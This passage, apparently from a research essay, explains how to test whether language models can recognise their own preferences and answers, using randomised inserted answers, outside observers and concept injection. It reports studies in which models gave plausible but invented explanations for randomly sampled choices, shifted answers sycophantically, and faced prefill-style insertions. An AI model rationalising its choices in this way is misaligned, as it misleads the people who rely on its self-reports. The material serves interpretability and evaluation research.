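These results seem to conflict with the success of fine-tuned models in reporting decision weights. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a rate across many situations isn't represented anywhere while the model answers a single prompt, so the model can't look it up. For example, a model can give in to a user without representing how often it does so. Decision weights may be different, because a model needs something like Macbeth's dislike of large condos every time it chooses a condo for him.

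General knowledge can also make a model's report of ordinary preferences look like self-knowledge. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) measured what twenty models from ten providers chose when they had to carry out the tasks they picked. All twenty had similar preferences. A model that only described what AI models tend to like would therefore be right about itself much of the time.

How well a model's stated preferences match its choices also depends on which answers researchers allow. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared the values models stated in the abstract with their choices in specific scenarios. When models could answer the abstract questions neutrally, their remaining statements agreed much better with their forced choices. Like a consistency filter, the neutral option leaves out comparisons on which a model has little or no preference. But when models could also stay neutral in the scenarios,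 many did so consistently, and agreement fell to around zero or below. A model's apparent self-knowledge can therefore change with the answer options, even if its preferences stay the same.

### When a model that favours A answers B

Suppose a model answers A to a question in 70% of new conversations, but has just answered B. In another new conversation, it reports that it favours A and would choose it about 70% of the time. This report describes the model's general tendency accurately, but doesn't explain why the model answered B.

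Suppose a model prefers A to B, and the sampling software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and outputs A if the number is below 0.7. For a model with no preference, the cutoff would be 0.5. A number above 0.7 produces B in both cases. The preference for A lowered the probability of B from 0.5 to 0.3, but the draw produced B anyway. If the model reports that it chose B because it prefers B, it is wrong about its preference. If it reports that it prefers A, it is right, but that is a reason for the answer it didn't choose.

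The preference causes an A answer only when the number is between 0.5 and 0.7, which is the case for 20 of every 70 A answers, or 29%. For the rest, the number is below 0.5 and the model would have answered A without any preference. The model could truthfully report that its preference made A more likely, but without the number it can't determine whether a particular A answer depended on that preference.

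A model that picks A 70% of the time may also prefer B on some occasions. Suppose it always picks A when A is listed first, but only 40% of the time when A is listed second. If both orders are equally common, it picks A 70% of the time overall. It picks B only when B is listed first, and in those conversations it favours B by 60 to 40. Its report that it generally favours A would still be correct, but just before it answered B, it was favouring B because of the order of the options.

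## How can self-attribution be tested without the output giving away the answer?

The simplest test is to let a model answer, ask whether it preferred that answer beforehand, and compare its reply with its measured preference. In an invented example, a model answers 200 two-option questions and picks its usual option in 170 of them (85%). If its reply is always "yes", it scores 85% without using its preferences or reading its answers.

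Two other models also give 170 answers that match their preferences and 30 that don't. The first, the reading model, claims to have preferred 90% of the answers of each kind. Its claims are correct for 153 of the matching answers and 3 of the others, or 78% in total. The second, the selective model, claims to have preferred 90% of the matching answers but only 40% of the others. Its claims are correct for 153 + 18 = 171 answers, or 85.5%. Only the selective model's claims depend on its preferences, but it is correct for just one more answer out of 200 than the model that always says yes.

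Scoring the two kinds of answer separately makes the difference obvious. The selective model's two claim rates are 50 points apart, while those of the other models are equal. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, uses a comparison of this kind to test whether models notice changes to their own computation. If H is the share of altered runs in which a model reports a change, and F is the share of unaltered runs in which it does, its sensitivity is

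d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A model that always reports a change has equal rates, so its d′ is 0.

d′ also helps when some models answer yes more readily than others. A model with claim rates of 90% and 40% has a d′ of 1.53, and one with rates of 99% and 80% has a d′ of 1.48. The two models are about equally sensitive, although the gap between the rates is 50 points for the first and 19 for the second.

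### Measuring the preference first

A better test starts by measuring the model's preferences in fresh conversations that don't contain the answer it will later judge. Asking a model to disregard text already in the conversation is not a substitute. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave two models yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They compared each model's answers when the prompt included the person's race and gender with its answers in a fresh conversation that left them out.

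Knowing these details changed the log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.34 for Qwen2.5-7B and 3.85 for GPT-4.1. When the researchers asked the models what they would have decided without knowing the details, their answers differed even more from the ones they had actually given without knowing, by an average of 5.46 and 9.24. A change of 1.34 multiplies the odds by about four, and a change of 5.46 by more than 200. When the researchers gave the models a version of the case without the details and told them to consider only that version, the differences were still 3.81 and 7.25. A model's answer about what it would have preferred had it not seen an answer is likewise a self-report that needs checking.

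The number of fresh answers also affects how precisely a preference can be measured. If a model picks an option in 28 of 40 conversations, its measured preference is 70%, but the true figure could easily be 56% or 84%. Luck will therefore partly explain why some questions appear to produce the strongest preferences, just as it partly explained why some items appeared closely matched in the free-choice experiments. A researcher can avoid this by using half the answers to sort the questions into weak and strong preferences and the other half to estimate how strong those preferences are.

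### Letting a coin choose the answer

The researcher then has to decide which answer to show the model as its own. Using the model's real answers is a problem because those that go against its preference come mostly from questions where that preference was weak. Suppose the model picks its favourite option 99% of the time on half of the questions and 71% of the time on the rest. Then 97% of the answers that go against its preference come from the questions where the preference was weaker.

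A model can appear to know its preferences when it only recognises which questions are clear-cut. If it claims 95% of answers to clear-cut questions and 75% of answers to the others, regardless of what the answers are, it will claim 87% of the matching answers and 76% of the mismatching ones. The 11-point difference arises entirely because more of the matching answers come from clear-cut questions.

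Tossing a coin to choose the displayed answer removes this problem. Each question is then equally likely to appear with the preferred option or the other one, so the two groups contain similar questions on average. With a model, the researcher can also run every question both ways in separate conversations.

The two versions should differ only in the option they support. One-word answers are safest, because "Harbour" and "Forest" leave little room for differences in style or quality. They also keep the test focused on preference, since a model can't tell that a plausible forgery is forged.

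### Weak preferences and different wordings

Questions on which the model has only a weak preference are a useful check, though a consistency filter removes them. If a model's claims depend on how strongly it favours harbours, it should disown "Forest" more often when it picks harbours 95% of the time than when it picks them 60%.

Wang and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in Claude Opus 4.5. They grouped questions by how many of Claude's seven earlier answers to each had agreed, then inserted text that argued for the other option. The more consistent Claude had been, the more often it returned to its usual answer. However, it denied writing the inserted text at about the same rate in every group. The strength of its preference affected what it chose but apparently not what it said about who had written the text, a difference that would not have shown up if they had tested only the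 firmest preferences.

Questions on which the model has no preference are also useful. If it picks tea and coffee equally often, but claims a displayed "tea" as its own answer in 85% of runs and a displayed "coffee" in 55%, its claims must depend on something other than its preference, possibly how easy each answer is to defend.

The researcher should also ask about each answer in several wordings, because the wording can change which model seems better at recognizing its own output. When Wang and colleagues asked models whether they had produced earlier work on software problems, Claude Opus 4.5 reached a balanced accuracy of 80% under one fairly plain wording, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 54%. Under a wording that named prefill attacks and asked for reasoning first, the ranking reversed, with Opus 4.5 at 52% and Opus 4.6 at 78%.

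Some wordings of the question should reverse the meaning of "yes", for example by asking whether the model would usually have picked the other option. A model that agrees with every wording will then contradict itself.

Finally, some conversations need to contain answers that the model really gave, to measure how often it disowns an answer when nobody has interfered. In Wang and colleagues' preference test, most models almost never disowned their own text, but Gemini 3 Flash disowned 7.9% of it when the text included the start of its reasoning. Wu's choice-blindness experiment on models had a comparable control, in which the user described the model's choice correctly and did not press the model to change it.

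### Reading the results

The table continues the invented example, but a coin toss now determines each displayed answer. A different language model, acting as an outside observer, has also judged the selective model's transcripts.

| Who makes the claim | Genuine answers | Displayed answer matches the preference | Displayed answer does not match | Difference between the last two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
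| Reading model | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
| Selective model | 83% | 90% | 40% | 50 points |
| Outside observer | 79% | 85% | 45% | 40 points |

The reading model identifies almost every answer as its own, including answers it would rarely have given. We would expect this if it infers a preference from whatever answer appears in the transcript.

The selective model claims 83% of its genuine answers, close to the rate expected if it treated genuine and inserted answers alike. It claims 90% of displayed answers that match its preference and 40% of those that don't, and 85% of its genuine answers match, so the expected rate is about 0.85 × 90% + 0.15 × 40% = 82.5%. The figures therefore give no sign that it recognises its own text. If it claimed 95% of its genuine answers, something in the text would probably be revealing which answers were inserted.

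The 50-point difference shows that the selective model's claims are related to its preferences. To find out whether the model needed private access to make those claims, we need to know how well an observer without that access could have done.

The outside observer reads the same transcripts and judges whether the model that supposedly wrote them preferred the displayed answers. The questions it receives should match the selective model's as closely as possible. Ferrara uses a fixed rule to rewrite each question from the first person to the third, so that differences in wording don't favour either side.

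Many preferences are easy to guess, so an observer can score well even though a coin chose the answers. The twenty models in *AI Revealed Preferences*, for example, had similar tastes. The invented observer scores 40 points this way, so at most 10 of the selective model's 50 points are evidence of private access.

The figure is a maximum because a better observer might score above 40. Ferrara proposes taking the best result from three observers: a fresh copy of the model under test, a stronger model, and a classifier trained on other transcripts. The experiments used only the fresh copy, which Ferrara considers the weakest of the three. That limitation didn't matter much in these experiments, because the models failed to beat even the fresh copy, but anyone claiming private access would need to test against all three.

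The 10 points could also be due to chance. With 200 displayed answers of each kind, the 95% confidence interval is about −2 to 22 points if the runs are independent. Narrowing it to 5 points either way would take about 1,100 answers of each kind. These should cover many different questions, because repeating the same few would reveal little about the model's other preferences.

Even a reliable 10-point advantage wouldn't show that the model had recalled an earlier preference, since it could have worked out its choice again from the question. A fresh copy of the same model could do that too, whereas another model tends to choose differently.

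Comparing a model with a fresh copy of itself therefore tests something different from comparing it with an unrelated observer. In their study of temperature, Song and colleagues compared models' judgments of sentences they had just written with judgments of such sentences made from the outside, both by the same models and by others. If a fresh copy of the selective model reached 49 points, nearly all of the selective model's advantage would come from something it could work out about any transcript containing that question. If the fresh copy reached only 40, the advantage would depend on the transcript appearing as the model's own. That result would be more interesting, although the change from "you" to "the model" might itself affect the answers.

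Researchers can lower the observer's score by using preferences that are hard to guess, such as the random ones that Plunkett and colleagues trained into GPT-4o. This makes any advantage the model still has over the observer easier to interpret, but it doesn't rule out that the model worked out the answer again.

### Changing the leaning but not the text

For a stronger test, the researcher has to change the model's preference without changing anything it reads, for example by concept injection. Suppose the selective model claims the displayed answer "Forest" as its own in 40% of runs on questions where it normally favours harbours. The rate might rise to 65% when the researcher adds an activity pattern that favours forests before the answer appears, but only to 42% with an unrelated pattern.

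The transcript is the same in all three conditions, so the 23-point difference between the matching and unrelated patterns must come from the change inside the network. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* uses the same reasoning to rule out inference from text.

As with the planted "bread", the researcher would need to check that the forest pattern also changed the model's free choices. The unrelated pattern must also be a fair comparison. Researchers usually give it the same mathematical size as the forest pattern, but Ferrara points out that a random pattern of equal size tends to disturb a model less. It would be better to adjust the unrelated pattern's strength until it changes the model's output about as much as the forest pattern does.

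The injection should stop before the model reads the follow-up question. Otherwise it may change how the model interprets the question, which Ferrara calls "probe-encoding perturbation". Researchers often try many layers and strengths, so they need to retest the best setting on new samples. Singh and colleagues did this after searching for the setting at which each model detected injections most accurately.

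These controls would show that the claim depended on internal activity, but the model could still have worked out its answer again from an altered representation of the question. Atkinson and colleagues argue that accurate behaviour alone is often not enough to establish introspection. They look inside the network for evidence that the choice and the report share a cause.

### When there is no difference

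If the selective model had claimed matching and mismatching answers at the same rate, this could mean either that it had no access to its preferences or that the experiment was too small or insensitive to detect that access.

Ferrara's study shows how to distinguish these possibilities. Eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters had to say whether someone had altered their computation. Across 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered runs, the AUROC was about 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. An equivalence test bounded any undetected effect at less than 0.15 percentage points of AUROC, which is much more informative than reporting no statistically significant difference.

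A precise result near zero could still come from a broken test, so Ferrara also trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B to report such changes. It correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones, although the test alterations were absent from its training. A simple classifier that read the internal activity of two models without this training also detected the changes, with accuracies of 95.8% and 75.0%, even though those models' answers didn't reveal them.

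These results show the danger of relying on a single kind of answer. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B gave the same yes-or-no reply on every run that could be scored, but it reported lower confidence when its computation had been altered, which distinguished altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647. The results come from artificial disturbances in fairly small models, so they don't show that large models are unaware of their preferences.

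*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) substituted words in the replies of 19 models and found a similar mismatch. The substitutions lowered the probability that every model assigned to the text that followed, but the share of replies that explicitly flagged a problem ranged from 1% to 46%. A model that doesn't flag a substitution may therefore still have responded to it internally.

A deliberately easy case can show whether a model can give the answer the test requires. Wang and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B almost never disowned ordinary insertions. It disowned 1.0% of them when they were rewritten in capital letters with many exclamation marks, and 95.7% when they were rewritten in a childish internet style full of stutters and "uwu". The model could therefore answer "not me", although such strange text may also draw a model into role-play.

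Tests that ask models for reasons also need an easy case, in which the reason is already in the conversation. In the secret-choice experiment described earlier, *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* reports that when an option was picked by random sampling, the models gave explanations that fitted it, whichever it was. When the researchers had supplied both a choice and a reason in advance, the models gave the supplied reason. Since the models could repeat a reason they had been given, their explanations of the random choices look like rationalisations rather than a general failure to follow the task.

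### What can still go wrong

Even a randomised experiment can give a misleading result if the two versions differ in some unintended way, or if the researcher discards runs afterwards. The table lists the most common errors, with a symptom and a remedy for each.

| Error | Symptom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The inserted answer has an unfamiliar style | The model disowns it even when it supports the preferred option | Use one-word answers, or imitate the model's ordinary replies |
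| The software adds hidden formatting tags | Removing the tags changes the model's verdicts | Compare the exact text that reaches the model in each condition |
| The probe suggests its answer | Claims about genuine answers change with the wording too | Use several wordings, and reverse the meaning of "yes" in some |
| An earlier probe stays in the conversation | The answers to two probes agree more than they do in separate copies | Ask each probe in its own copy of the conversation |
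| The researcher drops refusals | Some conditions have far fewer valid runs than others | Count refusals as a separate outcome, and report how much they could change the result |
| The model's own behaviour defines the subset | The groups contain different questions, despite the coin toss | Choose subsets using measurements made before the answer appears |

Style is hard to control because a model may not sound like itself when it writes on instruction. In Wang and colleagues' preference test, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 9% to 35% of the insertions, all of which it had written itself. When the researchers gave it five of its ordinary replies to imitate while writing the insertions, it disowned only 0% to 6%, although they still argued for the option it didn't prefer. Most of its earlier success must therefore have depended on how the insertions were written.

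Formatting tags are hard to spot because they may not appear in the transcript researchers read. In Wang and colleagues' study, the tags on GPT-5.2's messages were visible only in the raw request. Leaving the tags in shifted Claude Opus 4.5's verdicts by 24 percentage points on one set of chats and by 8.5 points in the opposite direction on software tasks. Because the effect varies in size and direction, researchers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

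A suggestive probe may affect only the model's willingness to say yes, or it may help the model tell the answers apart. Suppose a warning about tampering changes the selective model's claim rates from 90% and 40% to 70% and 20%. The difference is still 50 points, so the warning has mainly made the model less willing to say yes. If the rates become 90% and 20%, the warning has helped the model tell the answers apart. That help may come from revealing which clues to look for, so the outside observer should receive the warning too.

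Asking a model one question can change its answer to the next, because the model reads its own earlier reply. Suppose a researcher asks two questions about one transcript, each in a separate copy of the conversation. The model says yes to "Did you write this answer?" in 70% of runs and to "Did you prefer this answer?" in 60%. If these replies are paired at random, both should be yes in 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of pairs. If asking both questions in one conversation produces two yeses in 58% of runs, the first reply is influencing the second. Given Christian and Mazor's findings, telling the model to ignore its first reply is unlikely to solve this.

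The test with internet slang shows how much excluding refusals can matter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 disowned 99.7% of those insertions, but that figure comes from 1,978 valid runs, compared with 3,468 for the insertions in capitals. Wang and colleagues excluded refusals triggered by the models' safeguards, which presumably explains most of the gap. If all the missing runs counted as failures to disown the text, the rate would be 57%. That is still a majority, but exclusions on this scale could create or hide a 10-point effect in another experiment. Ferrara counts malformed replies as outcomes and runs the analysis both with and without them.

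Selecting runs by the model's behaviour can undo the randomisation from the coin toss in the same way. Suppose half of the questions produce firm preferences and half produce weak ones. When the displayed answer goes against its preference, the model objects in 60% of runs on the firm questions and 20% on the weak ones. If the researcher studies only the runs without an objection, two thirds of the mismatching answers will come from questions with weak preferences. About half of the matching answers will still come from those questions, because the model has little reason to object to a matching answer.

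Comparisons between models have the same problem if each model gets only the questions it answered consistently. For this reason, Wang and colleagues caution against comparing their models directly. A fairer comparison would measure the strength of each model's preferences beforehand, give every model the same questions, and account for preference strength in the analysis.
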